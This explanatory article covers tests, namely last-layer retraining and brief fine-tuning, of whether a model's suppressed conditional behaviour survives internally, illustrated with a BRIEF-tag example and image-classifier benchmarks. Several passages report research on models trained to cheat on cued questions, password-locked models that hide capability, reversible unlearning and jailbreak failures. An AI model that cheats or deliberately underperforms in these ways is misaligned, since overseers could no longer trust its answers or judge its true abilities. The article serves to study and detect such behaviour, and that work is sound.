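# Last-layer retraining and brief fine-tuning as tests of whether a model's conditional behaviour was deleted or suppressed

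## What it means for a conditional pathway to be deleted or suppressed

Last-layer retraining and brief fine-tuning are two tests that take little compute, used on a neural network that has stopped showing a behaviour it once showed under a particular condition. Researchers use them to find out whether later training destroyed the internal steps that produced the behaviour, or left most of those steps in place and overrode them. They often cannot tell which happened from the model's outputs alone.

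Suppose a developer trains a language model to answer in a sentence or two when the prompt begins with the tag BRIEF, and at normal length otherwise. Later the developer rewards the model for long answers, after which it writes at length even when the tag is present. The tag is the condition, the part of the input that should determine which behaviour the model shows. The conditional pathway is the series of internal steps by which the model detects the tag, carries that information forward and uses it to change the answer.

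*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a reward under which a longer response scores higher than a shorter one, whether or not the answer is right. Developers can also reward length unintentionally, because scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained to grade answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length-related biases in every reward model it examined, some towards long answers and some towards short ones.

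A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer applies its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, to the previous layer's result and passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. The final layer is usually linear, which means that for each possible output it multiplies each number in the last hidden state by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the input, h(x) the last hidden state and g the final layer. In a language model the possible outputs are pieces of words, so the model repeats this scoring many times to produce a long answer.

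Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In training by reward, the model produces answers, a program or a reward model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Neither procedure contains an instruction to remove anything. Any change that lengthens the tagged answers is rewarded, even if the model still detects the tag exactly as before.

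### Three stages of the pathway

The pathway can fail at any of its stages. If the early layers no longer detect the tag, all of its effects disappear. For example, if BRIEF also made the tone more formal, the formality is lost along with the brevity. If the early layers detect the tag but later ones no longer carry the information forward, the tag stops affecting length, though an effect that branches off earlier may survive. The information may also reach the final hidden state but be given no weight by the final layer. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that small changes close to the output can severely reduce a model's measured performance while leaving its internal features intact. A developer who measures only the length of answers sees the same result in all of these cases.

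A pathway is deleted when its internal steps are gone and the model would have to relearn the behaviour. It is suppressed when most of the steps remain but no longer determine the output. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, use a similar idea to define a capability. They divide each input into a part that identifies which capability the model should use and a part for the capability to operate on. A model has the capability if a linear readout of the hidden state at some layer gives the right result, even if the capability never shows in the output.

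Jain and colleagues listed three possible explanations for why a behaviour disappears after fine-tuning. The model may have learned a thin transformation on top of the old capability, which they call a wrapper. It may have lost the capability altogether, or it may now use a different capability instead. In one experiment, they trained small models to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b on data where b always occurred exactly once more than a. A model can solve that task by counting a and adding one. When the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the ability to count a, which is evidence against deletion. These were small models trained on artificial tasks, and work from 2026 has shown that the result depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts.

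### How different damage produces the same behaviour

A model with only two features is enough to show the problem. Let c be +1 when the tag is present and −1 when it is absent. Let s be +1 for a factual question and −1 for an open-ended one. The last hidden state is the pair (c, s), and the final layer computes

output = a·c + b·s.

The model answers briefly if the output is positive and at length if it is negative. With a = 3 and b = 1, the tag always determines the length of the answer.

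Suppose the later rewards went mostly to brief answers on factual questions and long answers on open-ended ones. The type of question then becomes a shortcut cue, an input feature that predicted the right answer in training but is not what should decide it. Training could make the model follow that cue in at least three ways. It could set a to zero, remove c from the hidden state so that the pair becomes (0, s), or leave a unchanged and raise b to 5.

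| Tag | Question | Original model | a set to zero | c removed from hidden state | b raised to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | factual | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| present | open-ended | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| absent | factual | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| absent | open-ended | −4 | −1 | −1 | −8 |

All three altered models answer factual questions briefly and open-ended ones at length, whatever the tag. With a at zero, the first number in the hidden state is still +1 or −1 according to the tag, and anyone who inspects the hidden state can read it off. With c removed, that number is always zero. Yet these two models give identical scores on every input, so no quantity of prompting will separate them. The third model, where the shortcut cue outweighs the tag, makes the same decisions with different scores, and a developer who can see the scores would notice that the tag still moves them. (Always writing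 at length, as in the opening case, needs only a large negative constant in the sum.)

Real networks can come close to this arithmetic. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where the background, water or land, always matched the bird. On test pictures that included mismatches, worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classified least accurately, was 38.4%. With a plain grey background instead of the scenery, it was 94%. The network represented the bird, the core feature that should decide the answer, well enough, but the background outweighed it. The scores for a picture were also roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network had been pretrained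 on a large general image collection, so some of its bird features may have come from that earlier training.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) suggests that shortcuts gain an advantage because, early in training, their contribution to the scores grows faster than that of the core features. A strong enough shortcut may also keep the network from learning the core feature properly, leaving little for any test to recover. Kirichenko and colleagues observed this when they paired a hard core feature, a photograph of a car or truck, with a very easy cue, a handwritten digit that predicted the label perfectly.

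Yong and colleagues prove that a model can match another's outputs on every example in a dataset while its hidden states differ. They also measured this difference in image classifiers after unlearning, which is training meant to remove the influence of chosen data. One method, SCRUB, cut accuracy on the unwanted class to 0% and kept 98.98% on the others. They compared its hidden states on images of the unwanted class with those of models trained from scratch without that class. On a similarity index, the SCRUB model scored 0.517, the original model before unlearning scored 0.580, and another model trained without the class scored 0.800. A low score does not mean that the class is still recoverable, since a badly damaged network also scores low. Finding out what remains usable requires a direct attempt to use it.

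### What each hypothesis predicts

Last-layer retraining freezes every layer except the final linear one and fits that layer again on new data. For the two-feature model, the new data should contain all four combinations of tag and question type equally often, with the tag alone deciding the correct answer length. When applied to shortcut cues, this procedure is called deep feature reweighting. If the hidden state is still (c, s), fitting makes a positive, pushes b towards zero and gets every example right. If the hidden state is (0, s), no choice of a and b does better than 50%, because half the examples at each value of s require a brief answer and half require a long one.

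If last-layer retraining fails, the pathway may still be mostly intact, because the refitted layer can use only the information that reaches it. The early layers may still detect the tag while a later layer blocks that information. The second test, reverse fine-tuning, covers this possibility by briefly training all the model's weights towards the behaviour it lost. If the pathway's steps survive, a small repair anywhere along it should be enough, and the behaviour should return after very few examples. Otherwise, the model has to build the steps again.

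"Very few" needs a baseline, because fine-tuning can also teach a model new behaviour. Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible when brief retraining brings performance almost back to its original level, but their definition involves only the tested model. A model that had never learned the behaviour might reach the same level on the same examples. The predictions therefore refer to a comparison model, which is like the tested model but never learned the conditional behaviour.

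| State of the pathway | Refitting only the final layer | Fine-tuning the whole model on a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed at the output, or outweighed by a shortcut cue | The tag controls length again | Faster return than in the comparison model |
| Suppressed earlier, so that the information no longer reaches the final layer | Little or no return | Faster return than in the comparison model |
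| Deleted | No more return than in the comparison model | About the same pace as the comparison model |

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied the fine-tuning test to models they had trained to produce nearly identical outputs. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and a second one of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until almost no difference remained, and trained a randomly initialised network to the same target. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned the language far faster than the other two, which learned at about the same pace. They found the same pattern for multiplication and division in models that had kept addition and subtraction.

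A fast return does not prove that training undid the suppression, though. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose weights had been edited to change their behaviour. Further fine-tuning substantially restored the old behaviour in some of them, but its changes along the edited direction were nearly at right angles to the ones that would have reversed the edit (an average cosine of 0.071), so the behaviour had returned by some other route. A fast return is therefore evidence that usable parts remained in the network, and weaker evidence that the original pathway is running again.

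### Deletion and suppression as ends of a scale

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to treat suppression and deletion as the ends of a scale along which a model moves as fine-tuning continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues trained small language models on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon almost stopped producing the other half, but their hidden states still represented the dropped expansions as equivalent to the retained ones, and the models could still interpret them in context. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

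Suppression comes from a steady push in one direction, so the time it takes is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The later loss of the hidden information comes from random variation between batches of training examples, which makes the weights wander. Weights that wander take longer to move the same distance, so the time this loss takes is proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes suppression take about ten times as long and the loss about a hundred times as long. Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all weights towards zero, can make the loss happen sooner. Deletion is only a by-product of training for long enough.

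Luo and colleagues also retrained their models on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning. From points between the fast process and the slow one, the models relearned the three higher levels of rules much faster than a new network learned them. This advantage shrank with longer fine-tuning, and by the last starting point only the topmost level kept it. But relearning began to slow while the hidden states were still intact, because the model had been giving the dropped rules lower and lower probability and retraining had to reverse that first. At every starting point, the lowest level took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. These results come from a single run, but if they hold more widely, slow relearning alone is poor evidence of deletion.

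A model trained on English and French showed the same order of events when it was then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. The model recovered French at once if French text was added back to the training data before that point, but much less readily if it was added later.

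Where a model sits on this scale matters most to someone who relies on a behaviour being gone. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a cue pointing to a wrong option. With the cue, the model switched to that option on 70.3% of the questions it got right without it. Fine-tuning on 1,000 corrected examples cut this rate to 5.9%. Another 2,000 examples of cheating raised it to 35.5%, but this is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks, since it had also taken 2,000 examples to instil the habit. A separate follow-up is more worrying for a developer, because 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning with no cheating in them raised the rate from 5.9% to 11.1%. Before it was trained to cheat, the model had a rate of 26.1%, so some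 of that rise may be an older tendency coming back.

Other developers want the behaviour back. The one who rewarded long answers, for example, may still need the BRIEF tag to work. A small repair will restore the behaviour if the pathway is only suppressed, but if it was deleted, the developer has to teach the behaviour again. Developers can also plan for this before fine-tuning. When Luo and colleagues added a sufficiently strong pull towards the original weights during fine-tuning, the models still stopped producing the dropped rules, but their hidden states retained information about those rules throughout the run.

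## Measuring the lost behaviour and choosing comparison models

Both tests measure how much of the lost behaviour comes back, so the developer has to decide how to measure it before retraining anything. The measure should be how much more often the model answers briefly when the prompt has the tag than when it doesn't. Counting brief answers to tagged prompts is not enough, because a model that has become terse on every prompt will answer those briefly too, even though the tag has no influence on it.

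### The conditional effect and the recovered fraction

The conditional effect D is how often the behaviour appears with the condition present, minus how often it appears with the condition absent:

D = P(behaviour with condition) − P(behaviour without condition).

For the BRIEF tag, the developer takes a few hundred questions, sends each one to the model with the tag and again without it, and counts the answers under some fixed length, say 40 words. D is 1 if the tag fully determines the length and 0 if it makes no difference. The recovered fraction R is the share of the lost conditional effect that a test brings back:

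R = (D after test − D before test) / (D of original model − D before test).

Suppose the original model answered briefly on 92% of tagged prompts and 6% of untagged ones, so that D was 0.86. After the rewards for long answers the figures are 9% and 5%, and D is 0.04. Retraining the last layer raises them to 70% and 11%, which makes D 0.59. Then

R = (0.59 − 0.04) / (0.86 − 0.04) = 0.55 / 0.82 ≈ 0.67.

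R is unreliable when the model has lost little of the behaviour. If the rewards had lowered D only from 0.86 to 0.81, an error of 0.03 in the final measurement would move R by 0.6.

The results should also report the two probabilities used to calculate D, because a combined score can hide a large change in one of them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. In one case they changed only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In a logic test, the share of true statements that the model labelled true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other kinds of statement stayed the same. They attribute the drop to a shift in the model's default answer rather than a lost ability.

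### Building the pairs

Each question has to appear both with and without the tag. If the tagged prompts were mostly factual and the untagged ones mostly open-ended, D would mix the effect of the tag with the effect of the question. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) generalises this idea to contrast sets, which are groups of similar inputs, each with its own correct answer. A model passes a set only if it gets every input right. With pairs, D equals the share of questions where the model passes minus the share where it does the exact opposite (a reversal). In the example above, the 0.59 might consist of 62% passes and 3% reversals. With 400 questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions would then be about ±0.05.

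The two prompts in a pair should differ only in the condition. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which examines language models that grade answers, attaches a label about its source to each of two answers and then swaps the labels, keeping the wording, punctuation and capitals of the label sentences the same. A developer can similarly add a third version of each prompt, with a neutral word such as NOTE in place of the tag, to test whether the model responds to BRIEF itself or to any capitalised word at the start.

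The developer should also check that the members of each pair still differ in the exact form in which the model receives them. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used prompts with and without a cue pointing to a wrong answer. For one type of cue, the two prompts were identical in 24% of cases after the software had processed them, and the study excluded those cases from its rates. If it had included them, each would have contributed a difference of zero. At that rate, a true D of 0.86 would be measured as 0.65.

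*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used a related check. It tested models on familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as arithmetic in base 9, and separately asked for the next integer after a given number to see whether the model had understood the rule at all. The equivalent check here is to ask the model which word its prompt begins with. A correct answer rules out a formatting fault, but it isn't evidence of a conditional pathway, because a model may be able to report a word that has no effect on the length of its answers.

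### Why the examples must cover both states

If the retraining data contains only tagged prompts with brief answers, the easiest way for the model to fit it is to shorten every answer. Suppose the retrained model answers briefly on 98% of tagged prompts and 97% of untagged ones. Its rate on tagged prompts is higher than the original model's 92%, but D is 0.01 and R is (0.01 − 0.04) / 0.82, or about −0.04, so retraining has not restored the conditional behaviour.

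The training examples should include each question twice, once with the tag and a brief answer, and once without the tag and with an answer of normal length. The test examples need the same structure, or they won't detect a model that answers briefly whether or not the tag is present. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark, so a test of whether refusals have returned also needs harmless requests alongside the harmful ones.

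An experiment can deliberately leave out one state if it is meant to answer a different question. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these models on good answers without the password, and counted it a success if scores without the password rose to the level of scores with it. Success shows that the capability was available, but complete success also brings D close to zero, because the model now answers well with or without the password.

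### The models to run side by side

Even a high R on well-made pairs should be compared with the R of a comparison model, since the examples may have taught the behaviour afresh rather than restored it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring what a model learns in bits to help distinguish these two cases. A simpler check is to train other models on the same examples, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate.

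| Model | Where it comes from | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Copy saved before the rewards for long answers | The examples or the scoring hold every model below full recovery |
| Model under test | The same model after those rewards | Before the test: the conditional effect never went away |
| Comparison model | Same base and later training, but never learned what the tag means | The examples alone are enough to teach the behaviour |
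| Randomly initialised network | Same design, no training | A new final layer could find the tag in any network |

The original model's score is the upper limit for a retrained model, but the choice of training examples can keep its score below that limit. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models to explain mistakes in code, using reference explanations as examples, the models never scored as well as they did with the password. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked models had learned to imitate closed almost all of the gap. So the best training examples for the BRIEF tag are the original model's own answers. Retraining the original model in the same way also helps, because it shows whether the procedure itself lowers D. If the original's D falls from 0.86 to 0.70, for example, a recovered fraction of 1 was not achievable.

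Jain and colleagues used comparison models in their experiments, and Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, turned the comparison into a single ratio. They took image generators that had unlearned one class of image and retrained each on 20 images of that class for 50 steps. They divided the change in how often the class appeared by the same change in a model that had never seen the class. When the unlearned class was male faces, the ratios were between 1.33 and 1.53. The unlearned models picked up the class faster than a model new to it, which suggests that they had kept something of it. When the unlearned class was the handwritten digit 1, the ratios were between 0 and 0.32, which Mandal and Gottwald take as a sign that the digit was gone.

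That second conclusion is less secure. Deletion alone should give a ratio near 1, so a ratio far below that suggests that something is interfering with learning. The method that scored exactly 0 also left the generator producing unrecognisable images, and a broken network may relearn slowly regardless of what it has kept. Each ratio also comes from a single run scored on 128 generated images, too few to rank the methods by small differences.

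The comparison model's pretraining run makes a large difference. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities. The models differed only in their random seed, and their final training losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then taught all of them to calculate an angle from four cities, using examples where the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside. On questions that mixed the two groups, the best accuracy each model reached ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A comparison model from a different pretraining run might therefore learn slowly by chance, which would make the model under test look as if it had retained the lost behaviour.

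Larger models show a similar pattern. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 one-billion-parameter language models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal. The failure rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.984 for two models built on the same base, and 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Models pretrained from the same seed on different hardware agreed hardly more than models pretrained from different seeds.

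The comparison model should start from the same base weights as the model under test. In the BRIEF example, the developer would return to that base and repeat all the later training with one change. The tag would appear in the examples as often as before, but on long and short answers alike, so that it carried no information about length. The comparison model would then get the same amount of training and the same rewards for long answers without learning the condition.

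The developer includes the randomly initialised network mainly to avoid misreading the results of last-layer retraining. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that small classifiers do surprisingly well even on the hidden states of untrained networks, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses random networks as a reference for that reason. A tag at the start of a prompt is an easy signal, and some trace of it may survive a pass through random weights. Because an untrained network cannot write sentences, the developer has to fit a layer that only predicts "brief" or "long" from the last hidden state, and do the same for the other models. If this layer is 80% accurate on the untrained network, 80% accuracy on the model under test is no evidence that its pathway survived.

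### When no comparison model is available

Mandal and Gottwald had no comparison model for their largest generator because they could not afford to train another from scratch. Anyone testing a model whose early versions and training data are private faces the same difficulty.

If the developer of an open-weight model has published its base version, that version can substitute for a proper comparison model. It never learned the tag, but it also never received the rewards for long answers. It therefore has less to undo and may learn the tag faster than a proper comparison model would.

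Another option is to shuffle the examples. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) tested whether a student model could acquire a teacher's coding ability by training on the teacher's choices in prompts unrelated to code. The student scored 51.22% on a coding test, 5.03 points more than a control that trained on the same prompts with the teacher's choices shuffled among them. For the BRIEF tag, the control would be a second copy of the model under test, retrained on the same questions and answers with the tag assigned at random. If D rises only with the correct tags, the rise comes from the link between tag and length in the examples, not from retraining in general. The control cannot show whether the model retained that link from before or learned it during retraining.

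The developer can teach the model under test a meaningless new tag with the same number of examples and see whether it learns BRIEF sooner than the new tag. This comparison is imperfect because the base model already knew the English word "brief", which gives the old tag an advantage. The new tag can also use any later stages of the old pathway that still work, which narrows the gap.

### Held-out data, repeated runs and the pass mark

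The measurement must not reuse questions from retraining, and both members of a pair should stay on the same side of the split. Greenblatt and colleagues used 10% of each set of problems to train the weak model, 40% to lock the strong one, 30% to try to unlock it and 20% for scoring. Holding out questions of the same type may still not be enough. In Yang and Park's experiment, the median model scored 0.89 on new questions of the type it had trained on, but many models that did well on those questions failed on the mixed ones. For the BRIEF tag, the developer could keep a whole subject, such as cookery, out of the retraining examples and measure D on it separately.

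Scores also vary when nothing of interest has changed. Even the same model can score differently when tested again. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a safety test of 100 attack prompts five times per model and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points. Repeating the training adds more variation. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary instructions with five different seeds, and after four passes through the data it complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The usual margin of error for a benchmark of that size, 3.4 points, reflects only the choice of questions, not the larger variation between training runs.

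How much the seed matters depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on 13 tasks. The standard deviation of its accuracy ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.22 on another. Runs with similar accuracy can also give different answers. On a task about word meanings, the standard deviation was 2.83 points, yet two seeds gave the same answer to only 79% of the questions. Two runs with the same D may likewise have recovered the behaviour on different questions.

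Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of seeds that each model in a comparison needs:

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)².

σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the true difference to detect. The constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 seeds per model, and detecting one of 3.2 points requires about 40, more than they could run. The tests described here usually look for larger differences. If D has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, six seeds per model are enough to detect a gap of 0.10. For a gap of 0.20 the formula gives two, but two runs are too few to estimate σ well, and one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs collapsed by nearly eight points. A more sensible minimum is five runs each for the model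 under test and the comparison model, with every result reported.

Before seeing any of these results, the developer should write down the number of examples and training steps, the answer length that counts as brief, and the lead in R over the comparison model that would count as evidence of suppression. Otherwise it is easy to keep adding examples until the behaviour returns and then call that number "a few". A reasonable rule might require an average lead of 0.3, treat anything between 0.1 and 0.3 as inconclusive, and disregard any run where the share of brief answers to untagged prompts rises by more than 10 points. Chang and colleagues fixed both their predictions and the rules for reading them before each experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same before they used reinforcement learning to make their model obey instructions to think in English. Obedience rose by 9.1 points,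 which they judged a real gain, but they still reported that it fell short of the pass mark they had set.

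## Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues devised deep feature reweighting in 2022 to fix classifiers that relied on a shortcut. The first of the two tests uses the same procedure.

### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues first train a network without correcting for the shortcut cue. (A tester skips this step and starts from the existing model.) They then freeze every layer up to the last hidden state and discard the final layer. They run a second, smaller set of examples through the frozen layers once and save the resulting hidden states. All later fitting uses these saved states, so it takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images.

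The second set has to be group-balanced. A group is one combination of label and shortcut cue, such as waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. They rescale each number in the hidden states to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across this set, then fit a new final layer by logistic regression. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the fit minimises

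Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

over the weights w and the constant b, where zᵢ is the rescaled hidden state of example i. The first sum shrinks as the scores move further to the correct side of zero. The second sum is the l1 penalty, which charges for every non-zero weight in proportion to its size, and λ sets how heavily.

The penalty matters because the hidden state usually contains more numbers than there are examples. For the bird pictures, the new layer had 2,048 weights and about 500 images to fit them on, so it could get every image right by using accidental patterns. An l1 penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 87.7% instead of 92.9% on the bird pictures, and 86.0% instead of 88.3% on a dataset of faces. To choose λ, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the held-out data, kept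 the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the layer on all the held-out data.

Balancing by subsampling discards most of the examples in the larger groups. To use more of the data, the method repeats the fit ten times with different random subsets and averages the ten sets of weights. Because the layer is linear, this is equivalent to averaging the scores of ten separate layers. On the face data, one fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%, while averaging more fits added little.

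The balanced set should also exclude examples used to train the frozen layers. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the original training data instead, worst-group accuracy after retraining dropped to 90.2% on the birds and 80.7% on the faces. The frozen layers produced different hidden states for rare-group images from their training data than for new images of the same kind, so a final layer fitted to the old images did not suit the new ones. For the BRIEF tag, the questions should therefore not come from the examples used to teach the tag or from the later training that rewarded long answers.

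### Waterbirds

The bird pictures come from the Waterbirds dataset, whose makers pasted photographed birds onto pictures of land or water so that the background could act as the shortcut cue. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. By these counts, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four numbers but assign them to different groups.

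Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, on four versions of this data. They tested each network on pictures of birds with scenery behind them and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy with scenery | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
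| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As the background became a better predictor in training, accuracy with scenery fell by more than 50 points, while accuracy on grey backgrounds changed by about one point. The 94.0% in the third row is close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. That network, shown in the last row, could not have learned the shortcut but still scored only 75.2% with scenery, so some errors on scenery come from unfamiliar backgrounds in general.

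The result does not depend on networks naturally preferring backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the shortcut. A network trained without mismatches between bird and background scored 36.1% on the full pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds with the bird removed.

### Results on four benchmarks

Deep feature reweighting changes how much the final layer relies on the cue, rather than removing the cue from the input. Kirichenko and colleagues applied it to the ordinary Waterbirds data and three other datasets. In CelebA, the network decides whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the training set. In MultiNLI, it decides whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "no" and "never" usually occur in contradictions.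 In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Shortcut cue | Before retraining | After retraining the last layer | Whole network trained with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
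| CivilComments | mention of a group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

All the figures are worst-group accuracies. The last column shows Group DRO, which trains every layer and gives extra weight to whichever group the network is currently handling worst. Its scores are within about three points of those from retraining only the last layer, so training the earlier layers as well gained little, and the problem was mostly in the last layer's weights. The evidence is weakest for MultiNLI, where last-layer retraining gained the least and fell furthest short of Group DRO.

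Average accuracy fell on all four datasets because the shortcut had been helping with the common groups. The largest drop was on CivilComments, from 92.1% to 87.2%. A tester should expect a similar drop and not interpret it as damage to the model.

Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the rare groups from the original training data. Retraining the last layer then raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments. The earlier layers had learned useful core features without any examples from the rare groups.

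The weak point of the Waterbirds result is pretraining, because most of the 92.9% was available without training the earlier layers on Waterbirds. A comparison network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% once its final layer was fitted to the balanced set, 4.2 points below the network that had trained on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy after retraining was only 53.9%.

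CelebA is better evidence. ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, about 15 points below the full result, and a network trained on CelebA from random weights recovered from 39.8% to 85.0%. The balanced examples alone could not have taught the task so well, since a network trained from scratch on them reached 77.8%.

A low score before retraining is a poor predictor of the test's result. One Waterbirds network trained with stronger weight decay had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, compared with 74.9% under the usual setting, but retraining its last layer raised this to 88%.

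Retraining the last layer does not always produce the desired behaviour. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, while people use shape. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the original network followed shape in 21.4% of decisions. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. The gap could mean that the last hidden state carried too little information about shape, but retraining the last layer cannot show whether an earlier layer carried more.

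### Dominoes

For a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked two pictures in each image. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut cue. The bottom picture was the core feature, which determined the label, and showed a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They trained small networks on these images from random weights, so pretraining could not have supplied the core feature.

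When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the refitted layer classified the bottom picture nearly as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the top digit always matched, all the networks classified images by that digit alone, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A refitted layer could still tell 7s from 9s with about 99% accuracy and separate coats from dresses well, but it did much worse on cars and trucks.

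As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained further networks on the top digits alone, then fitted a final layer to the two-part images. These networks had never seen a core feature before that step, but they scored 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. Of the networks trained with a perfect shortcut, only the one for 7s and 9s clearly beat its control. The clothes network scored about the same as its control, so its high accuracy is not evidence that it had learned about clothes.

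Recovery was similar with coloured digits, where the accuracy of a network that relied entirely on colour rose from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained without any link between colour and label reached 94.5%. That experiment had no equivalent control, so it is unclear how much of the 77.3% any digit network would have reached.

Refitting the last layer is also safer than blanking out the cue, as the two-part images show. Kirichenko and colleagues tried replacing the top digit with black, but a black square may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network could therefore still have been using the shortcut when the cue appeared to be gone.

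### Why the balance of the data matters

Earlier work had reported that retraining the last layer on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy even when that data was as unbalanced as the original training set. If so, a tester would not need to worry much about balance. Hill and colleagues tried to explain the improvement and rejected their first explanation.

They suspected neural collapse, in which the hidden states of all the training examples in a class converge on their average. That average would mostly reflect the common groups and bias the final layer. Held-out examples do not collapse in the same way, so refitting the layer to them might produce a fairer boundary, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

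Hill and colleagues checked each part of this account on the same four benchmarks. They measured the ratio of the spread of hidden states within classes to the distance between classes, which should approach zero under collapse. It did not, even after more than three times the usual training. The refitted layers were still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's margin predicted its accuracy poorly.

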